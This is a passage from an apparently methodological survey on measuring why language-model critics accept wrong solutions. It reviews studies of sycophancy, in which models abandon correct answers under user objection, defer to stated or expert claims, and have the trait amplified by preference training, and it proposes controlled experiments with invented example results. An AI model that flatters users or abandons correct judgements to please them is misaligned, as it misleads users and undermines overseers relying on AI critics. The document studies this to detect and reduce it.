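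A stronger critic might ignore confident wording because it has learned that confidence is poor evidence, or because it is more often sure of the answer and doesn't need the cue. An experimenter can separate these explanations by using the unaided-solving test to find problems that a weak and a strong critic solve about equally often, then comparing how much confident wording changes their verdicts on those problems. If it affects both critics about equally, the strong critic probably resisted it on other problems because it knew more of the answers. If it still affects the strong critic less, that critic may give less weight to confident wording, though it could also be better at finding errors in problems that both can solve.

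## Comparing critics before and after preference training

People often suspect that preference training makes critics accept wrong solutions, because raters may reward agreeable responses and so teach the model to approve. If so, the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from just after preference training should accept wrong solutions more often than the one from just before. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few open projects, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Tülu 3, publish a checkpoint from every stage.

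### One model at four stages

The experimenter gives the same wrong solutions and matched correct solutions to four checkpoints of one model: the base model, the fine-tuned model, the preference-trained model and the final release. The solutions should come from a source other than these checkpoints, so that only the critic changes. Comparing the fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints shows what preference training did, whereas comparing the base model with the final release mixes in the effects of the other training stages.

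Other things change along with the stage, and each needs a control:

| What else changes | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | Finished models expect special markers around each message, which may confuse a base model | Run every checkpoint both in plain text and in the chat format |
| Unreadable verdicts | A base model may ramble on without giving a verdict | End the prompt with "Verdict:" and compare the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" |
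| Accuracy | A later checkpoint may catch more errors because it can solve more problems | Have every checkpoint solve the problems unaided, and compare them on problems that all of them usually solve |
| Firmness | A later checkpoint may hold its own answer more strongly, so a proposed answer sways it less often | Measure how strongly each checkpoint prefers its own answer, and compare checkpoints at equal strength |

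Discarding unreadable verdicts can distort the false-acceptance rate. Suppose a base model gives a clear verdict on 60 of 100 wrong solutions and accepts 30 of those 60. Its measured rate is 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 40 it would have accepted. Reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts right after "Verdict:" gives a result for every solution, but the critic has no chance to reason first. To allow reasoning, the experimenter can let each checkpoint write its reasoning, then add "Verdict:" and read the probabilities.

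### The closest direct test

Lu and colleagues compared 12 base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with post-trained models from the same families. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the models checked their own solutions, the post-trained ones rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more wrong ones, and filtering out the solutions they rejected helped less. Post-trained Qwen3 models also accepted more wrong solutions from each other. Post-training did improve the checking of solutions from other model families, especially for Qwen3.

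The rise in self-checking doesn't show that the critics got worse, because the generator changed too, and a better solver's remaining errors are probably harder to catch.

The results for other families are more informative because most of the solutions were the same before and after post-training. If post-training had only made the critics more lenient, filtering should have helped less with other families' solutions too. The two sets of solutions were not identical, though, because Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as different families. The post-trained Qwen3 critics therefore also judged base Qwen3's solutions, while the base critics judged post-trained Qwen3's. This may have given the post-trained critics errors that were easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also discarded outputs without a verdict in the required format, which could have affected base models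 more.

These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training in both model families included reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Lu and colleagues compared models only before and after all of post-training. The studies in the rest of this section follow models from stage to stage, but none measures how often a critic accepts wrong solutions at each stage. Most measure how readily a model agrees with its user.

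### A claim in the prompt and an objection afterwards

The case against preference training goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In a set of human preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. But a year earlier, Perez and colleagues had found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

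Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from the usual measure, the flip rate. This is how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one that someone suggests. It depends both on how hard the suggestion pulls and on how firmly the model held its answer. The researchers separate the two using the probabilities that the model gives to each answer:

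- gap = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the suggested answer)
- push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model's firmness is the gap measured without the suggestion. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness.

Suppose a model gives $100 a probability of 80% and $96 a probability of 10%, so it favours $100 by 8 to 1. A user says "I think the answer is $96", which divides those odds by ten, to 0.8 to 1, and the model switches. A firmer model starts at 98% and 0.5%, or 196 to 1. The same suggestion cuts its odds to 19.6 to 1, so it keeps its answer. The push, measured as the drop in log odds, is 2.3 in both cases (the natural logarithm of 10), but the flip rate would make the firmer model look unaffected.

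Yao and colleagues measured push and firmness in 13 checkpoints from five model families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the models' leading answers firmer, multiplying the typical gap by 2 to 20. Post-trained models therefore tended to change their answers less often than their base models when the prompt contained a claim, even though the claim didn't push them less.

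Every base model already followed such claims and was swayed by much the same sources as its finished version. The researchers made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim moved a model more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference went the same way in the base and finished models.

Some apparent deference may have little to do with trust. Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Almost every solution a critic sees states an answer, so if reading "$96" makes a model more likely to produce "$96", some of the deference may be a tendency to repeat text, which the model could have learned in pretraining.

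When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model gave up answers it held equally firmly. Finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

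Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came after they had answered. The OLMo-2 models gave up even their firmest answers every time. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a tentative one. These results come from single-letter answers, mostly by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and critics that reason at length may behave differently.

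#### When the claim comes from an expert

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) made a similar separation in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It too found that instruction tuning, its term for all of post-training, mainly strengthened models' initial preference for the truth. Large models usually became harder to sway as a result, but small ones could become easier to sway.

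An expert's endorsement of a wrong answer flipped 55% of correct answers, more than any other kind of pressure tested. A user who was "very sure" flipped 47%, and a user who was very unsure flipped 17%. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, flipped fewer than 1%. Labeling a wrong solution "a professor wrote this" should therefore work more like an expert's endorsement than like saying the user is a professor, because the professor has vouched for a particular answer.

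The effect of such a label may also depend on the training recipe. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a professor's claim pushed base models about one unit of log-odds further than a bare mention did. This difference grew to between two and four units in the finished OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but hardly changed in models built on Llama 3.1.

### What the preference stage adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3.

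Two of the benchmarks concern opinions and personal advice, so we can learn little about critics from them. The third, SycEval, is more relevant. It measures how often a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one when a user disputes its answer to a mathematical or medical question.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger rise in how often OLMo 3 gave way. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% after. SycEval's users also offered reasons and citations. OLMo 3 already gave way to them 60.5% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for a rise.

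| Model | Study | Correct answers given up, before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Blank and colleagues | 12% | 32% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yao and colleagues | Lower | Higher |
| Tülu 3 8B | Blank and colleagues | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yao and colleagues | Higher | Lower |
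| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 53.4% | 48.0% |

The three studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. After preference training, the rate of accepting wrong solutions rose every time in OLMo and fell every time in Tülu 3, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the training.

Blank and colleagues traced the difference to the preference data. In about half of OLMo 3's data, the developers labeled every response from Qwen3-32B as preferred and every response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, instead of judging each pair. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they reversed the labels, it gave up 0.6%.

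The data contained no examples of a model wrongly giving in to an objection. Filtering out the most suspicious examples didn't remove the sycophancy, so it seems to have come from many small differences between the two models' responses. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model rate responses from a varied pool of models, then paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, preference training more than doubled the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in. So preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if no human rater rewarded agreement.

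#### When the reward favours agreement

The strongest argument that human preferences matter comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the model that RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training shifts the model toward responses with higher reward. Suppose a user wrongly believes that the shirt originally cost $96, and 20% of the model's responses agree before training. With β set to 1, that share rises to 40% if every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correction, and falls to 8% if corrections score one point higher. If the model almost never agrees before training, the share changes little in either case.

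The researchers then used public reward models to score responses that agreed with a false belief in the prompt and responses that corrected it. For roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts, and the effect grew with the number of responses. The same procedure made agreement less common on the other prompts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned version.

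The same preference training can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others, so a benchmark's average depends on which prompts it contains. This helps explain the mixed averages that Yang and colleagues found. Preference training could also change a critic unevenly, for instance by making it more lenient about essays but stricter about arithmetic.

### Why studies disagree about base models

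Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that models' susceptibility to misleading cues comes largely from post-training. They tested the base and post-trained versions of five models with cues such as a suggested answer or a misleading example. Four of the five base models changed their answers on less than 5% as many questions as their post-trained versions did. Llama 3.1's base model, for example, changed its answer 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the post-trained version.

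Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five model families and found that claims in the prompt easily swayed the base versions, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues compared the number of flips rather than the rate. An answer can flip only if it was correct to begin with, so a base model that answered few questions correctly in their format would have had few chances to flip.

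The fifth comparison, Qwen2.5, had the opposite result, with about 5,580 flips for the base model and 3,680 for the finished one. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They couldn't test whether this caused the result. Qwen2.5 is also one of the two families in the base-model comparison by Lu and colleagues, so the base model in that comparison may already have had some effects of post-training.

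In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found the same blurred boundary in other models. They followed 30 lines of models through 741 checkpoints, using short moral scenarios, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint had the same one to defend. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark.

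In most model lines, user disagreement made models more likely to abandon their verdicts even before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, it raised the probability of doing so by 24 percentage points at the end of the first phase of pretraining. The effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction-style data, still before fine-tuning. In Apertus 8B, the effect grew most during supervised fine-tuning. From base model to final release, the effect typically changed by 11 points, increasing in some lines and decreasing in others.

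A test of critics should include a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any instruction-style data, if the developer has published one. It also needs a control such as Huang and Cai's neutral remark, because the early OLMo 3 checkpoint changed its verdict 46% of the time even when the user hadn't disagreed.

Huang and Cai found that base models often give in to bare objections too, whereas Yao and colleagues found that they mostly don't. Yao and colleagues' models were defending their own correct answers, while Huang and Cai's were defending verdicts they might never have given. Small details of a test can also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of SycEval, reports that moving an instruction from one turn of the conversation to another changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of giving way by 19 points. That is more than twice the largest change Yang and colleagues measured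 at the preference stage.

Averages can hide changes too. Huang and Cai tried to predict which scenarios would make the finished Tülu 3 8B give way. Adding results from its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding results from a different model built on the same base removed only 19%. Two checkpoints of a critic might both accept 30% of wrong solutions but accept different ones, so it is worth comparing which solutions they accept as well as how many.

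### From agreeing with a user to judging someone else's work

A critic usually judges work by a third party, so it has no user to agree with. The solution it judges is most like a claim in the prompt, which sways models even before post-training. An objection comes after the verdict, as when the critic rejects the $96 solution and the solution's author replies "Are you sure?" The evidence on objections therefore applies mainly to systems in which a generator can argue with its critic. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a follow-up message than when they judged both sides at once.

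Claims and objections also seem to work differently inside the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small set of heads carried the user's stated opinion to the place where the model chose its answer. Disabling these heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy when the user stated no opinion. Asking only "Are you sure?" worked through a different set of heads, which suppressed the model's original answer.

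The same method could test whether critics defer to solutions the way models defer to users. An experimenter would disable the opinion heads while the critic judges wrong solutions to problems it can solve. If the critic accepted fewer wrong solutions but still accepted correct ones, deference to the stated answer would be a likely cause of its errors. If nothing changed, evidence about how models respond to users' stated opinions would be less relevant to critics.

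A simpler experiment would show the critic the same wrong answer at each training stage, presented as the user's belief, the user's solution or a stranger's solution. If preference training raised acceptance of the user's solution but not the stranger's, the critic would have learned to please its user. If it raised both equally, the critic would more likely be lenient in general or defer to any written answer.

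### Training the generator instead of the critic

Preference training could also raise false acceptance by making the generator's mistakes more convincing, even if the critic doesn't change. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this by keeping the critics the same and changing the generator's training stage. The generators were Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the critics were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

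The critics judged each answer twice, once alone and once with the generator's reasoning. This let the researchers separate wrong answers that had fooled a critic at first from those that hadn't. On GSM8K, a set of school-mathematics problems, critics who saw Tülu's reasoning then rejected 71.7% of the answers that had fooled them if the fine-tuned checkpoint had written the solution, but only 60.2% if the DPO checkpoint had. Turned into false-acceptance rates, the full results are:

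| Generator | Problems | Had fooled the critic: fine-tuned | Had fooled the critic: DPO | Had not fooled the critic: fine-tuned | Had not fooled the critic: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 28.3% | 39.8% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 37.4% | 39.8% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | MMLU | 71.4% | 70.1% | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 51.5% | 57.3% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
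| OLMo 2 7B | GSM8K | 38.8% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MATH-500 | 28.7% | 28.3% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | 58.5% | 59.8% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU-Pro | 42.0% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

False acceptance rose after preference training in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the largest rise was 11.5 points, for Tülu on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's solutions more fluent, which hides the signs of error.

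The results for correct answers partly support this. Critics also accepted slightly more of Tülu's correct GSM8K solutions after DPO. With the two groups of answers weighted equally, d′ on GSM8K fell only from 2.18 to 2.06, while c rose from 0.27 to 0.47. On MATH-500, d′ rose from 1.38 to 1.56, and c from −0.02 to 0.19. So the critics became more willing to accept Tülu's solutions in general, but did not consistently get worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

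Some of the rise may have a simpler explanation, however. Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K increased from 66% to 82% between the two checkpoints, so about half of its wrong answers disappeared. If training mostly fixed the mistakes that were easiest to catch, the remaining ones would be harder to catch even if the writing had not changed. A test can control for this, as in the tests of style, by using only problems on which both checkpoints give the same wrong answer.

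Repeating the test with critics that work through the steps before judging would also help. The critics in this experiment gave an immediate verdict when they saw the full solution, and those that reason first may be less easily persuaded by a wrong one.

### Changing both in a 2 × 2 design

A developer who applies preference training to a model that checks its own work changes the critic and the generator at once. Suppose its false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50%. To find out why, an experimenter can have the checkpoints from before and after preference training each judge both checkpoints' wrong solutions. These invented rates show three possible results:

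| Critic | Author of the wrong solutions | If only the critic changed | If only the errors got harder to catch | If the new critic misses only its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Before | After | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| After | Before | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| After | After | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A self-checking test measures only the top and bottom rows, which are the same for every explanation. The explanations differ only in the two middle rows. Real results will probably reflect a mixture of explanations, which the experimenter can separate with the same regression used for a matrix of model families.

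As in the other designs, both critics should also judge correct solutions from both generators and solve the problems unaided. The fairest comparison uses problems that both generators got wrong.

If the critic did change, the experimenter can use Blank and colleagues' method to test whether the preferences caused the change. The experimenter trains three copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The first trains on the preference pairs, the second trains on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and the third only learns to imitate the preferred responses. If false acceptance rises in the first copy and falls in the second, the direction of the preferences matters. If it rises as much in the third copy as in the first, training on the preferred responses is enough to explain the increase.

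Running the experiment on both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would help test whether a tendency to give way to users also makes critics accept wrong solutions. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give way and Tülu 3 less likely. If the same tendency affects critics, OLMo 3 should accept more wrong solutions after preference training, and Tülu 3 should accept fewer.

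## Combining the tests in one experiment

Each of the earlier designs changes one thing at a time, so their results don't add up to an account of how much false acceptance comes from each cause. These invented false-acceptance rates show why:

| | Plain prose | Confident prose |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's errors | 20% | 30% |
| The critic's own errors | 30% | 60% |

Confident tone has an effect of 10 points when tested on another model's errors, but 30 when tested on the critic's own. Similarly, the difference between the critic's own errors and another model's is 10 points in plain prose and 30 in confident prose. Adding the two smaller effects gives 20 points and adding the two larger ones gives 60, whereas the rise from the lowest rate to the highest is 40. The measurements are all correct, but they differ because each cause matters more when the other is present (an interaction).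 Only an experiment with all four combinations of tone and error source can show this.

### One lineage and two other families

A feasible version uses six critics. Four are checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B (base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final), and the other two are finished models of similar size from other families, such as Gemma and Mistral. Qwen would be a poor choice because OLMo 3's preference data contains many Qwen3 responses. The final OLMo checkpoint and the two models from other families also serve as generators.

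Each generator attempts a few thousand competition problems, 16 times each. The experimenter keeps the problems that every generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For each of these problems, the experimenter pairs a wrong solution from each generator with a correct one from the same generator, as close in length as possible. The wrong solutions are natural errors, which are needed to test the shared-error account. This also reduces the selection problem, since all the generators' errors come from the same problems. However, the results apply only to problems of medium difficulty for these models.

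Each solution then appears in plain or confident wording, with or without padding, and with or without the sentence "You wrote this solution", regardless of whether the critic wrote it.

The critic judges one solution per session. Putting twenty in one prompt would be cheaper, but a verdict can then depend on the verdicts before it, and a judge's strictness can vary from batch to batch. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) has to model both effects.

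One problem therefore needs 6 critics × 3 generators × 2 solutions × 2 tones × 2 lengths × 2 labels = 288 judgments. Half of these can go. Instead of all eight combinations of tone, length and label, the five trained critics can judge four:

- plain, short, no label
- confident, long, no label
- confident, short, labelled
- plain, long, labelled

Each tone still appears equally often with each length and each label. However, the experimenter can no longer distinguish the effect of any one factor from an interaction between the other two. The label "You wrote this solution" means little to a base model, so the base-model critic judges the four unlabelled combinations instead. This leaves 144 judgments per problem.

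Dropping the correct solutions would also halve the number of runs, but then a more lenient threshold would look the same as a loss of sensitivity. Each critic should also solve every problem eight times unaided, which adds 48 runs per problem.

### How many problems it takes

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 50%, with an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. If the two tones use different problems, each tone needs

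n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

problems, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. That makes 770 judgments in total.

If the critic instead judges every problem in both tones, the experimenter can look at the problems on which its verdict changes. Say that confident wording turns 15% of the verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 5% the other way. Verdicts then change on 20% of the problems, with a net rise of 10 points, and the experiment needs

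n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.1²)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 155

problems. This calculation goes with McNemar's test, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* also uses to work out power for paired detection experiments.

The saving depends on how consistent the critic is. If the net rise is still 10 points but verdicts change on 40% of the problems, the number of problems needed doubles to about 310. Some critics often change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In the restaurant study, Chen and colleagues ran every prompt three times, and MiniMax M2.5 gave conflicting answers on 16.8% of them, compared with about 1% for the two Claude models. The experimenter should measure this in a pilot before choosing the number of problems.

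Interactions take more judgments to detect. The experimenter might want to know whether confident wording raises acceptance of the critic's own errors by 10 points more than it raises acceptance of other models' errors. This takes about four times as many independent judgments, roughly 3,100 instead of 770, because the result is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the data.

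Pairing helps here too. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* explains that any interaction between two-level factors can be reduced to one number per item. Here that number is the effect of tone on the critic's own error minus its effect on the other model's error. If those two effects vary independently from problem to problem, about 300 problems with four judgments each are enough.

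Testing six accounts also gives six chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by six raises the number of problems needed from 155 to about 240, and from 300 to about 460. A target of 500 problems is therefore reasonable, and it requires 72,000 judgments and 24,000 unaided attempts. Jin and colleagues collected more verdicts than that in their matrix experiment, so an experiment of this size is practical.

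Even 500 problems may be too few to show that two modest causes both contribute. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* found that, in simulated medical trials, confirming the separate contributions of two drugs could take eight times the sample needed to detect their joint effect. Trials that were too small were much more likely to indicate that one drug worked than that both did. A small study of critics could likewise point to tone alone as the cause when shared errors matter just as much.

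### Why repeated runs add little

Running a critic ten times on each of 50 problems gives as many verdicts as running it once on each of 500, with far fewer problems to prepare, but the ten verdicts on one problem are not independent. A critic that doesn't understand what a discount applies to will accept the $96 solution in most of its ten runs. Those verdicts give strong evidence about how it judges that problem but very little about how it judges the other 49.

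Yang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. When one judge voted several times on the same pair of answers, its errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Under the formula for panels of judges, ten runs with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent runs. Using the majority of five votes instead of one vote raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

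*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the uncertainty in a score between two sources, the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Running each question more times reduces only the uncertainty from the answers. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run of each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this can turn a model's uncertainty about a question into a fixed right or wrong answer.

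The versions of one problem are related, so the analysis has to treat the whole problem as the unit. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

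A study with many judgments on few tasks can look more precise than it is. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments on only 19 tasks. They estimated that labelling the reviews multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.67.

### One model for all the causes

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate the effects together. For wrong solutions, it could be:

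log-odds of acceptance = critic + generator + β₁ confident + β₂ long + β₃ labelled + β₄ own + β₅ solves + β₆ same answer + (problem) + (solution) + (problem × critic)

| Term | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Critic | Whether some critics accept more than others; differences between checkpoints show what each training stage changed |
| Generator | Whether some generators' errors are harder to catch |
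| Confident, long | The surface-cue account |
| Labelled | The authorship account, as far as it concerns labels |
| Own | Whether critics favour their own solutions for some further reason, such as style |
| Solves (share of unaided attempts that are right) | The inability account |
| Same answer (share of unaided attempts that give the solution's wrong answer) | The shared-error account |

The terms in brackets are random effects. They let acceptance rates vary across problems, solutions and pairings of problem and critic, so that related judgments don't count as independent evidence. Problems get random effects because the experimenter wants to generalise to similar problems. The six critics are not a random sample, so each gets its own fixed effect, as the judges do in *CyclicJudge* (2026). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical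 Models*, show how such models can also estimate the difficulty of each question.

Jin and colleagues' regression had no terms for the critic's unaided answers, and they left open whether the own-error effect came from shared blind spots, style or something else.

Leniency and deference have no coefficients of their own. They show up in the remaining errors, where a critic accepts a wrong solution that is plain, short, unlabelled and written by another model, even though the critic can solve the problem.

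The experimenter then fits the same model to the correct solutions, leaving out either "solves" or "same answer" because the two are identical for these solutions. As in the tests of tone and length, comparing the two fits shows whether a rewrite made the critic more lenient or made the errors harder to find. If the model uses z instead of log-odds, its coefficients give the changes in the signal-detection measures c and d′. The change in c is half the sum of the two tone coefficients, and the change in d′ is the tone coefficient for correct solutions minus the one for wrong solutions.

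The experimenter can add interactions, such as confident × own, but some interactions appear only because of the scale used to measure acceptance. If confident wording multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.25 everywhere, it raises a rate of 10% to 20% and a rate of 50% to 69%, so the second rise is about twice as large in percentage points. For this reason, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns against interpreting an interaction that is smaller than the smallest main effect. The interaction in the opening example holds in odds as well as in percentage points, since confident wording multiplies the odds by 1.7 for another model's errors and by 3.5 for the critic's own.

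### Fixing the plan in advance

Being able to choose among many prompts, models and analyses gives experimenters many chances to find the result they want. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number seen earlier. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse.

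Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro's template also calls for the exact prompts and model versions, the rules for handling unreadable responses, and the number of prompts the researchers tried in the pilot. Researchers can still adapt the experiment if the preregistered plan specifies how. For example, they might plan to switch to harder problems if the critics reject more than 90% of the wrong solutions in the pilot.

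Preregistration protects less here than in medicine, because anyone can run the whole experiment on an open model before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study for the next model released, which nobody can have tested yet. An experimenter could explore freely with OLMo 3, then register the same analysis for the next open lineage.

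The plan should also define what counts as no effect, since a nonsignificant result may only mean there was too little data. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets equivalence bounds in advance. With bounds of ±5 points, the experimenter would rule out a meaningful effect only if the whole 95% interval fell between −5 and 5.

### Reading an invented result

All the results below are invented. The first table is for the final checkpoint of the lineage.

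| What changes | Wrong solutions accepted | Change in points (95% interval) | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to confident | 40% → 50% | +10 (8 to 12) | 83% → 89% |
| Short to long | 44% → 46% | +2 (0 to 4) | 86% → 86% |
| No label to "You wrote this solution" | 45% → 45% | 0 (−2 to 2) | 86% → 86% |
| Other families' solutions to its own | 41% → 53% | +12 (8 to 16) | 85% → 88% |

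With bounds of ±5 points, these results rule out a meaningful effect of length or of the label. They don't rule out an effect of seeing a solution in the critic's own turn, which this experiment doesn't test. The results remain consistent with the surface-cue account for tone. Confident wording raises c by about 0.26 and barely changes d′, so it makes the critic more likely to accept solutions overall without making it worse at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

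The critic also accepts more of its own wrong solutions. Its unaided answers show why:

| Critic's usual unaided answer | Share of its own wrong solutions | Share of others' wrong solutions | Accepted, whoever wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| The solution's wrong answer | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| A different wrong answer | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Within each row, the author makes no difference to the acceptance rate. The 12-point gap arises because the critic's own solutions more often contain its usual mistake, which is consistent with the shared-error account but not with a preference for its own style. The regression can allow for very plausible wrong answers that might attract every critic, because all six critics judge the same solutions. A general inability to solve the problem has little additional effect, since the acceptance rate is only 5 points higher when the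 critic gets a different wrong answer than when it gets the right one.

If the critic accepted its usual mistakes as often as other errors on problems it fails (40%), it would accept 38% of its own wrong solutions instead of 53%. Shared errors account for 15 of the 53 points. Most of the remaining 38 points are not explained by any row of the first table.

The checkpoints give a clue to where that acceptance comes from:

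| Checkpoint | Wrong accepted | Correct accepted | d′ | c | Effect of tone on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 66% | 0.61 | 0.11 | +9 |
| Fine-tuned | 36% | 80% | 1.20 | 0.24 | +10 |
| Preference-trained | 46% | 87% | 1.23 | 0.51 | +10 |
| Final | 45% | 86% | 1.21 | 0.48 | +10 |

Fine-tuning made this critic better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones. Preference training then made it more willing to accept both. The base model already responded to confident wording, so preference training did not create that response.

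Leniency and deference explain equally well both the rise at the preference stage and the final critic's acceptance of 35% of wrong solutions on problems it can solve. Either would also raise acceptance of correct solutions, and neither depends on the label.

The deciding follow-up is to show the critic each wrong solution and ask for the answer to the problem instead of a verdict. If the critic repeats the solution's wrong answer, that suggests deference. If it gives the right answer, requiring it to write both answers side by side before giving a verdict would show whether it has a low threshold for accepting solutions or had never compared the answers. Running the follow-up on the fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints would show whether training increased deference. Telling the critic to be stricter would not distinguish these explanations, because a deferential critic might also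 respond by checking more carefully.

### Failures that spoil such experiments

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Ceiling effect | The critic rejects nearly all wrong solutions in every condition |
| Faulty answer key | Critics from unrelated families all accept the same "wrong" solution |
| Rewrites that leak the error | A model can tell wrong versions from correct ones with the problem and all the numbers hidden |
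| Prompts that imply a verdict | Acceptance of wrong and correct solutions moves together when the experimenter rewords the question |
| Unreadable verdicts | Some conditions have more missing verdicts than others |
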